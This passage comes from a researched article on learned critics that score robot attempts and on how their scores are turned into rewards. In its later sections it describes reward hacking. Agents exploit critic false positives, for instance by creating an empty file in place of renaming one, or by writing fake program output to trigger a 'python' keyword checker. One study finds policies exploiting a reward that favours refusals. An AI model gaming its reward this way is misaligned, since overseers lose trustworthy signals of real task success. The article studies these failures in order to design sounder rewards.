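So the critic learns from the dropped marker only that the attempt as a whole was worse. It has to learn to lower its progress score in frame 5 indirectly, from rewound videos and from the layers that the progress head shares with the preference head. In one example that the team shows, the critic's score rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and falls sharply when the marker drops, while RoboReward's score stays high.

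The broader evidence comes from 976 recordings that the team made at three institutions, with some robots that were not in the training data. They trained versions of the critic with and without the comparisons:

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
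| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons improved the ranking of attempts even when the only bad examples were rewound videos and videos of other tasks. Natural failures improved it further. VOC scores barely reflected the difference.

RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter critic had a tau of 0.50 on the same recordings. Robometer had 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its advantage came from more and better data rather than from the new losses. Pretraining was indispensable, since a 500-million-parameter network that wasn't built on a VLM ranked attempts at chance level (0.01) after training on the same million trajectories.

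### Robots trained with these critics

*RoboReward* reports the most direct test, because it includes a person as one of the critics. A robot arm practised two tasks for 6,000 steps each, neither of which was in the 8-billion-parameter critic's training data. At the end of each attempt, the reward came from that critic, a person who marked success or failure, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots.

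| Source of reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per cell, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly due to chance, but the gap between the two models on the monkey task is large. The failures in these trials were natural, and the robot used a different kind of arm from the one in RoboArena. The trials are therefore better evidence than the benchmark results that training on artificial failures prepares a critic for real ones.

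Robometer then compared its critic mainly with RoboReward's smaller one. On a single-stage task, a pretrained policy started at 20% success and, within 45 minutes of practice, reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it went from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Since the top grade also ended the attempt, the robot learned the mistake and had no chance to correct it. People only had to reset the scene, because the critic decided when the task was done.

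Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times higher than the best alternative in their robot experiments. The 2.4 comes from two tasks in which a robot learned from a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy recordings. The 4.5 comes from data selection, in which the critic picked 100 relevant clips for each task from a collection of unlabelled play and a policy learned by imitating them. The practice experiments average 2.5, but this combines two very different ratios, about 1.5 for the single-stage task and 3.5 for the two-stage one. Such ratios can be large because the alternative rarely succeeds, so the success rates themselves are more informative.

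*Large Reward Models* found much smaller gains in simulation. The team trained separate progress, completion and comparison critics from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using videos from 24 sources with labels based on time alone. They used the critics to improve a policy on ManiSkill3, a simulated benchmark. Success rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress critic, and to 60.7% with a reward that used the simulator's exact state. In the same set-up, Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward's larger critic 53.4%. Summing the three new critics' scores gave 55.3%, worse than using any one of them. The team trained only one policy per critic, and results varied by about 2 points between evaluation runs, so the order of the critics is uncertain. Even a perfect critic might not have gained much here, since the exact-state reward added only about 5 points.

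The same progress critic did more for real robots. The team collected 60 attempts per task, scored them, and retrained the policy by imitation on the better ones. They repeated this with scores from the untrained Qwen model:

| Task | Before | Scores from untrained Qwen | Scores from trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
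| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Each figure is based on 60 trials. Special training made the critic more dependable, but not better on every task. The model without this training did better on the tissue task but made the policy worse on two others.

### Comparisons that are out of date

Several of these results depend on general models that their makers have since replaced. RoboRewardBench compared its critics with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and the lead over GPT-5 mini was only 0.026 grades. The monkey and drawer experiment used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for comparison, and Google has since released a second generation. Robometer's tests used GPT-5 mini to run GVL and to detect failures. *Large Reward Models* and *DenseReward* compared their critics only with open models of up to 8 billion parameters.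 Those comparisons can show that training improves a small model, but not that a small trained model beats a large general one. With newer models, Describe and Assess has matched or beaten Robometer at ranking attempts without any special training.

In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues (a different team from Robometer's) tested both trained critics and newer general models on detecting lost progress in 1,117 videos. They used the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, and all the scores were low. Given whole sequences of frames, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.37 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.35. The best trained critic with a single camera scored 0.27, Robometer scored 0.21, and RoboReward's smaller critic, whose five grades are too coarse to register most changes, scored 0.07. In one video, a robot that is supposed to put books back knocks over the shelf,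 and only five of the nine critics shown lowered their estimates of its progress.

The trained critics did better on other measures. The top tenth of attempts, ranked by final score from Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol, contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. So a critic that misses most setbacks can still be useful for choosing which attempts to learn from. The trained critics also responded more often than the general models when a robot put an object in the wrong place, which is hard to spot because the movement looks like progress. Robometer was among the best, but no trained critic detected more than half of these mistakes.

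## How is the score used to train the agent?

How much a critic's errors harm training depends partly on how the training uses the score. A critic that misses most setbacks can still help choose which attempts a robot should copy, but it could mislead the robot if its score is used as the reward at every step.

Most reinforcement learning methods compute an action's advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus the return that the value function predicted. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The designer has to decide when to convert the critic's score into reward and how much reward to give.

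### Rewarding the outcome

The simplest way to turn the score into a reward is to apply a threshold. AGILE, for example, gives a reward of 1 whenever the critic's probability of success is above 0.5. A threshold removes small fluctuations, since a score that varies between 0.6 and 0.7 produces the same reward. But it also means the agent gets no credit for raising the score from 0.1 to 0.4.

*RoboReward* instead grades each attempt once, at the end. This keeps partial credit and needs only one query, but every action shares the same grade. If a robot drops a cup at step 60, the low grade also counts against the 59 good steps before it. The value function needs many attempts to learn which steps tend to lead to low grades.

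### Why raw progress makes a poor reward

Suppose a critic estimates progress perfectly, the agent receives the critic's score as its reward at every step, and the attempt ends when the task is finished. An agent that finishes in ten even steps gets a total reward of 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. An agent that hovers at 0.8 for 100 steps gets 80. Because finishing the task ends the reward, the agent learns to get close and stop. Discounting doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.9, hovering is still worth 8.0 and finishing only 3.0.

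The problem is smaller when every attempt has the same length. An agent that finishes in ten steps and stays in the finished state for another 90 collects 95.5, more than it would get by hovering. Raw scores also suit tasks such as kneeling, where the goal is to hold a pose. Raw progress can also work as a reward in other tasks. Memmel and colleagues used it to train a robot to put a banana in a bowl, and the robot reached 100% success.

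A safer rule rewards only the change in progress since the previous step. The agent that finishes then receives a total of 1.0, and the one that hovers receives 0.8. The rule must penalise lost progress as well as reward gains. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back give a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this loop forever. If a move back also subtracts 3, the same loop gives −2.

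### Potential-based shaping

Paying the change in progress still gives the hovering agent 80% of the reward for an unfinished task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by keeping a separate reward for success and adding a bonus at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, and Φ the potential, a number that indicates how good a state is. A critic's progress score can serve as Φ. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

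(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Over T steps, it comes to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the designer also sets the potential of every end state to 0, only −Φ(first state) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it.

The table compares the three rules for the two agents above, with γ = 1 and a success reward of 1 in the last row.

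| Reward | Finishes in ten steps | Hovers at 0.8 for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw progress at every step | 5.5 | 80 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Success reward plus potential-based shaping | 1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the hovering agent gains 0.8 as its score rises and loses it again when the attempt ends. With γ = 0.9, it also loses reward while hovering, because each step at a score of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08.

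*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potential is very bad. Any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless more is assumed about the environment. Klassen's slides note that shaping lowers the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

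The potential affects how the agent explores. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose value estimates start at the potential. A critic's score used as the potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of value, which the agent can correct through experience.

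In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) take advantage of this tolerance for errors. A small VLM picks which of two images from the agent's attempts is closer to the goal. A separate network learns from these choices, and its output, kept between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. The upper limit is needed because success gives a reward of 1 and the last step subtracts the current potential. If the potential could reach 1.5, the step that finishes the task might earn −0.5. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks. They argue that wrong labels from a small VLM only reduce the speed-up, whereas in a method that uses the learned score as the reward itself, they could change what the agent learns to do.

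### Where the guarantee stops

Adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the critic's mistakes can't change it either when a programmed checker or a person supplies the success reward. But if a critic supplies that reward too, the agent still gains as much from a false positive as it would without shaping.

The theorem also describes the best policy, not how fast an agent finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based method sped up learning only marginally. The method's main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

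The original theorem assumes that Φ depends only on the current state, but many critics score the video so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the guarantee holds even if Φ takes the history of states as its input, because the sum still telescopes. However, a value function that receives only the current image can't predict a bonus that depends on earlier images, which makes learning noisier.

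When a critic scores frames in hindsight, −Φ(first state) can vary between attempts, and the agent's later actions can influence it. Describe and Assess, for example, scores the first frame after seeing the complete attempt, so that frame might get 0.1 in one attempt and 0.3 in another. Scores that depend on the action also cause problems. A 2015 method was presented as a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that the conversion can change the best policy and proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training instead.

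A critic that keeps learning during training changes the potential. Müller and Kudenko rely on a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds in this case, provided each bonus subtracts the score the previous state had when the agent reached it. Suppose the agent starts in a state scored at 0 and moves to one scored at 0.5. An update then raises that second state's score to 0.7, and the agent moves on to a state scored at 0.8. With γ = 1, subtracting the old score gives total bonuses of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the final state's score. Subtracting the new score gives only 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.6.

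Müller and Kudenko also recompute the bonuses of stored experience after each update. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the proof for changing potentials doesn't by itself cover this recomputation. It makes all the stored rewards match the new potential, but the value function still contains estimates based on the old one and takes time to adjust.

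### Withholding reward from uncertain progress

Another way to limit the damage from a bad score is to withhold the reward. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a critic that compares the robot's behaviour with a video of one successful attempt. The video replaces the written instruction, but the rule for withholding rewards would work with any critic that can estimate its own confidence.

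RARM cuts the reference video into short overlapping clips and gives each one a progress value based on its position. During training, it compares the robot's latest five frames with every reference clip and finds the best match. If the match is strong enough and lies further along than any earlier confident match, the robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0, and the progress estimate doesn't change. Each clip has its own threshold because some movements get higher similarity scores than others. Yang and colleagues set each threshold by comparing the reference video with itself and subtracting a fixed margin of 0.5.

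Under this rule, a robot gets no reward for hovering or repeating a stage. But the rule isn't potential-based, because the robot keeps its reward if it later loses progress. It also gives the same reward for an advance of any size, so a robot that passes through many reference clips gets more in total than a robot that finds a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. RARM gave the failure 50% as much reward as the success, but 189% as much without its confidence test. Robometer and GVL, using the same rule without a confidence test, gave the failure 88% and 97% as much. This is only one pair of attempts, but it shows how much the test can matter.

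They then trained a real two-armed robot by adjusting the random noise that a frozen policy turns into movements. The table shows how many times out of 30 the robot succeeded after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
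| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's dense reward helped most with folding clothes, where the robot almost never completed all three stages by chance, so a sparse success reward gave it little to learn from. When the robot had to pass an object from one arm to the other, the dense reward did worse than the success reward.

RARM needs a video of each task being completed successfully, and its designers haven't tested whether it rewards a solution very different from the one shown. It is also likely to work poorly on repetitive tasks, where the same scene can appear at several levels of progress.

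### Turning written feedback into reward

A score doesn't show what went wrong in an attempt, so *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3-billion-parameter VLM to review each attempt and fill in a fixed form with the outcome, an error code, the frames that mattered and a suggested fix. A text encoder turns this feedback into a vector, and small trained networks map it into the same space as the camera images, the instruction and an image of the goal.

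The robot then gets two bonuses at each step, one based on whether its view has moved closer to the goal and the other on whether it has moved closer to the feedback. The feedback bonus is larger near the important frames, which a separate rule defines as those where the view is close to the goal or changing quickly. Both bonuses apply only while the task is unfinished, and they shrink as the robot's success rate improves.

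Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping, but their formula passes each change in potential through tanh, a function that compresses large values, so the bonuses no longer form a telescoping sum. Suppose the potential rises in two steps of 0.4 and then falls by 0.8 in one step. With γ and the scaling constant both set to 1, the two rises add 0.38 each and the fall subtracts 0.66, so the agent gains about 0.10 from the loop. Shrinking the bonuses reduces the incentive to repeat it, but their weight never reaches zero during failures.

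The method still did somewhat better than FuRL, the best earlier method in the comparison:

| Benchmark | Sparse reward only | FuRL | LaGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Meta-World tasks, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Ten Meta-World tasks, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Four Fetch tasks | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

The paper reports these gains over FuRL as 5.3%, 9% and 17%. These are relative increases, equal to 4, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points. With fixed goals, the whole gain came from two tasks that rose from 80% to 100%.

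Giving the feedback a fixed form seems to help. On six test tasks, the average success rate was 98.9% with structured feedback and 78.9% when the VLM wrote freely. Nearly all of the difference came from two tasks, pressing a button, where structured feedback raised the success rate from 10% to 93%, and pushing a puck, where it raised the rate from 67% to 100%.

### Comparing attempts in a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models, doesn't need a value function. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and training compares each attempt's score with the rest of the group:

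advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the critic overrates every attempt by the same amount, the advantages don't change, because subtracting the mean removes the error.

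If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the agent learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time will produce such a group 85% of the time, since 0.98⁸ is 0.85. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time also learns nothing from most groups, because they contain only successes.

Graded scores can break the tie between failed attempts. Four failures with final progress scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 get advantages of −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and +1.70, so the agent learns from the one that came closest. Potential-based shaping can't do this when GRPO compares total returns, because its bonuses add up to −Φ(first state) for every attempt and the failures still tie. The designer has to make the final progress score part of the reward itself, which gives up the theorem's guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

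Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small errors. If four failures score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only success. The 0.01 difference could easily be noise in the critic. Using a coarser grade or requiring a minimum difference between scores would prevent this but produce more ties.

### Learning from recordings

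A critic can also score attempts that already exist. The simplest method is to discard the bad ones and imitate the rest, as *Large Reward Models* did with a robot's own attempts. A milder version weights the imitation loss so that better examples count more.

Whole attempts often mix good and bad moments, so Memmel and colleagues score short sequences of actions instead. The advantage of a sequence is the progress score at its end minus the score at its start. For the task of pulling out a particular book, they had 50 good recordings and 100 in which the robot handled the wrong books before it succeeded. They ranked the sequences from all 150 recordings together and trained on the top 35%. Ranking within each recording would have kept the best parts of even the worst attempts.

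The policy can also be trained on all the data, including what filtering would discard, with the score as an extra input. This way, it learns what both good and bad behaviour look like. When the robot is running, the user sets this input to a high score. Memmel and colleagues used this method to train a robot to move a red book, with recordings that included 50 failures.

*Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo et al., 2023) uses the score to guide the policy while it acts. Its Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP) learns only from expert demonstrations. CLIP scores each frame against the instruction, and the policy learns to predict the expert's next action from the recent frames and the sum of the scores from the current frame onward. If a demonstration has four frames that score 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30, the sums are 0.98, 0.78, 0.56 and 0.30.

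When the policy runs, it starts with a target total and subtracts each new score as it arrives. Using the sum of raw scores as a reward would be risky because an agent could increase it by hovering near the goal, but this policy only imitates and doesn't try to maximise the sum.

The policy receives the instruction only through these scores, which helps when the demonstrations are ambiguous. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the far right during training, so an agent could learn to run right and ignore the coin. Kim and colleagues then moved the target to a random place, replaced the coin with a blue gem and changed the instruction to match. ARP reached 77.1% of an expert's success rate, compared with 64.0% for a policy that took the instruction directly as input. In a maze with several similar objects, the figures were 33.3% and 21.2%.

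Off-the-shelf CLIP wasn't accurate enough for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cup in positions it hadn't seen, so ARP did about as well as a policy without instructions. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the demonstrations, ARP's success rate rose to 50.9%, compared with 20.4% for the policy without instructions.

### How often to query the critic

Large critics are too slow and expensive to run at every step. The Meta-World attempts in the LaGEA experiments last up to 500 steps, so a million steps of practice is about 2,000 attempts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Describe and Assess needs 3.5 cents and 24 seconds per score. At that rate, scoring each attempt once would cost $70 and take 13 hours, or less time if several queries ran in parallel. Scoring every step would cost $35,000 and take about nine months.

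LaGEA queries its VLM once per attempt and uses small networks to spread the feedback over the steps. On nine tasks, it took an average of 92 minutes to finish learning, compared with 95 for FuRL, so the queries didn't slow training overall. Describe and Assess also makes a single pass over each attempt, usually scoring eight frames and using linear interpolation to fill in the scores between them. Müller and Kudenko query their VLM in batches and use its answers to train a small network that scores every step.

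Smaller critics can run more often. Yang and colleagues measured under 10 milliseconds per frame for RARM and under 100 for Robometer. At those speeds, a million frames would take RARM less than 3 hours and Robometer less than 28. On the real robot, they still ran RARM only once every four steps, or about five times a second.

Querying the critic more often doesn't necessarily improve the reward. If a single "yes" ends the attempt or moves the robot to the next stage, every extra check is another chance for a false positive.

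## How accurate must the critic be, and what happens when the agent exploits its errors?

Extra checks are riskiest early in training, when success is rare and, as the rename example showed, even a fairly accurate critic has low precision. If 2% of a robot's attempts succeed, and the critic rewards 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, only about 16% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. Raising recall to 100% would lift this only to 17%. Lowering the false positive rate does much more:

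| Attempts that succeed | Precision with 10% false positives | Precision with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

To reach 90% precision when 2% of attempts succeed, the critic would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%. But even 16% precision is somewhat useful. If a robot imitates only the attempts that the critic rewards, it will copy mostly failures, but successes will be eight times as common in that set as in all its attempts. Whether that is good enough depends on which failures the critic rewards.

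### Errors that are the same everywhere

Let e₀ be the false positive rate, e₁ the false negative rate and P the policy's probability of success. If both error rates are the same in every situation, the expected reward is

(1 − e₁)P + e₀(1 − P) = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)P

This expected reward is linear in P. As long as e₀ + e₁ < 1, a policy that succeeds more often earns more, despite the errors. In the example above, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8P, so doubling the robot's success rate from 2% to 4% raises it only from 0.116 to 0.132. This small difference makes learning slower.

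The factor 1 − e₀ − e₁ is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses its effect on GRPO, the method that compares attempts in a group. In the paper's model, accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, stays the same if J is 0, and falls if J is negative. Experiments that added artificial errors to the rewards of a language model learning to write Python found the same boundary at J = 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves that, for a simple learning algorithm, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/J². Compared with error-free rewards (J = 1), the bound is about 1.6 times as high at J = 0.8 and 25 times as high at J = 0.2.

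J counts both kinds of error equally, but false positives do more damage while success is rare. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time and a critic with J = 0.8, σ is 0.13 and the gap is 6.4 if all the critic's errors are false negatives. If they are all false positives, σ is 0.41 and the gap is 1.9. False positives add more noise because there are many more failures to misjudge than successes.

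The claim that noise makes learning "only slower" also assumes that training can continue for as long as necessary and that nothing limits how far the policy can change. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving far from the model it started as. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a penalty, noise lowers the final success rate as well. Training can also fail where the theory predicts success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly for language models that solve maths and coding problems. In one of them, a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

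A designer who knows e₀ and e₁ can undo their average effect by subtracting e₀ from the critic's verdict y, which is 0 or 1, and dividing by J:

corrected reward = (y − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

The average of y is e₀ + JP, so the average corrected reward is P. With both error rates at 10%, a "yes" gives a reward of 1.125 and a "no" gives −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a real success and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a failure. The correction increases the variance of the reward. With both rates at 45%, a "yes" gives 5.5 and a "no" gives −4.5, and the agent needs a great many attempts before these rewards average out.

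GRPO compares scores within a group, which cancels this correction if it is applied first, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply it after the comparison. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data, and the correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code. A later study applies the same kind of correction to computer-use agents.

### Errors the agent can seek out

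Suppose the critic makes only one mistake in the rename task. It accepts any folder that shows final.txt, even if the agent deleted draft.txt and created an empty file with that name. An untrained agent does this in 1% of its attempts, so a test before training would find a false positive rate of only about 1%. But a policy that always creates an empty file gets a reward of 1 every time, while one that tries to rename the file and succeeds 2% of the time averages 0.02. Training therefore pushes the agent towards creating the empty file, and the false positive rate rises towards 100%.

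The correction can't prevent this. With e₀ at 0.01 and e₁ at 0, the empty file still earns (1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1. Other constants wouldn't help, since subtracting one number from every reward and dividing by another positive number never changes which of two policies earns more. A separate correction for each state might help, but computing it would require knowing the true reward in each state, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Everitt and others that every agent can be misled if nothing is assumed about how rewards are corrupted.

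Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker that they had deliberately damaged:

| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one format | Slower learning, until the model stopped using that format |
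| Accepts answers close to the right number | Accuracy levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% for the keyword "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the undamaged checker. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, but the "python" model learned to write something like a program and make up its output. Collapse was possible even when the initial false positive rate was very low.

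The third row is closest to the near misses that robot critics tend to reward. By about step 50, the model was getting nearly every answer accepted. Since all the attempts in a group then had the same reward, the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used planted errors. Real checkers have their own errors, and some are harmless. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't change and the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. An error becomes dangerous only if the policy can learn to trigger it.

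Critics that compare embeddings have many errors of this kind. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took matching pairs of instructions and recordings and made them mismatch by putting "do not" in front of the instruction, playing the recording backwards, cutting off half of it or swapping the order of two steps. The critics still gave high scores. Such a critic could reward a robot for performing maintenance on a machine and then turning it off, even if the instruction was to turn it off first. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited the reward by repeating easy actions such as moving in one direction.

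Across three game worlds, agents trained with these critics often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. Huang and colleagues also added errors to a perfect reward, and false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. They got better results from a yes-or-no reward combined with a term that reduces reliance on noisy signals.

### Predicting which error the agent will find

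Predicting which of a critic's errors an agent will exploit takes more than a list of those errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict this by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it, with both rates measured before training. They trained a small language model on maths problems against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone gave the correct prediction in only 6 of those 12.

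All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If one attempt in a group of eight gets a reward, its advantage is +2.65, but if six do, each has an advantage of only +0.58. On a hard problem, a false positive is often the only reward in its group, so it has a large effect on training.

The original model gave the bad answers so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to add them during an earlier round of training. Without this step, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. The results are therefore good evidence about which loophole a model finds first, but not about how often an ordinary model finds one. They also concern written answers, and nobody has shown that the same product works for robots. The principle should still carry over, because a robot can't learn from a false positive that it never triggers. A developer can therefore learn more by testing a critic on attempts by the policy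 it will train than by testing it on a general benchmark.

### Rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an untrained VLM as a success detector for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a nut and fit it in place. The VLM often labelled the attempt a success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

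Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the model alone. It needs a few successful demonstrations, labelled to show when the task is complete. The method cuts each one into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so a single success also supplies many examples of an unfinished task. A second VLM looks at the critic's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it improves

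score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

and repeats this 100 times. Because false negatives count for so little, the search can get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything. The team therefore runs it ten times and takes the best result.

For a task in which the arm picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere, the new instruction reduced false positives on the clips from 26.1% to 0%, while recall fell from 100% to 68.8%. The critic got slightly worse as measured by J, which fell from 0.74 to 0.69, but the policy trained with the new instruction did much better. This fits both arguments above, since false positives add more noise when success is rare and are the errors that a policy can exploit. However, the 0% comes from the same three demonstrations that the search used, so the rate on the robot's own attempts could be higher.

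On four other simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40%, and it nearly matched training with the true reward on one of them. It also matched the true reward on a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot. Some of the new instructions describe objects more precisely or list conditions to check. Others misdescribe the scene but suit the critic, such as one that calls a blue stick red. An instruction fitted so closely to one model and one camera view may stop working when either changes, and the team warns about changes in visual conditions.

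*VLAW* and RARM also trade recall for precision. *VLAW* raises the threshold for "yes", which cut false positives on 40 trajectories labelled by people, and RARM uses a confidence test.

### Does better precision lead to better robots?

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a critic's accuracy with how much a robot policy learned from it. The policy practised inside a world model, which generates video of what would happen after each action. An off-the-shelf Qwen model acted as the critic, judging whether the attempt in the video had succeeded. The team also tested the critic on about 10,000 simulator recordings for each of four groups of tasks.

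On tasks with new objects, the critic had 91% precision and 92% recall. On tasks with new goals, it had only 61% precision and 24.5% recall. With the best world model, the policy's success rate rose by 33 percentage points on new-object tasks and by 11 on new-goal tasks. The team attributes the small gain on new goals to the poor critic.

That is plausible, but the new goals may simply be harder to learn. When the policy practised for about 2,500 attempts in the simulator itself with true rewards, it gained 32 points on new objects and 13 on new goals, almost the same as with the critic. Robometer had much lower precision on the new goals (27.5%), yet it led to a larger gain than Qwen with one world model and a smaller gain with another. Accuracy on recordings therefore predicted learning only roughly.

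A poorly trained critic made the policy worse, though. With a classifier trained on one demonstration per task and a world model that had never seen the tasks, the policy's average success rate fell from 43.4% to 31.7%. The classifier had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misjudged everything else.

World models add false positives, because an object can jump into place in a generated video. To catch these, the team replays every apparent success with the same actions and new random noise, and ignores the attempt if the critic rejects the replay. This raised the average gain from 6.0 to 8.9 points. Replaying removes the video generator's chance errors, but the critic will still reward a failed attempt if it misjudges both videos.

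### Model size, reward design and algorithm

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied several conditions at once. Here the policy is itself a VLM. It sees an image and a question and has to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger VLM, which took no part in training on this task, judged how often the trained models exploited the reward:

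| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only, favouring refusals | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus keywords from a correct answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
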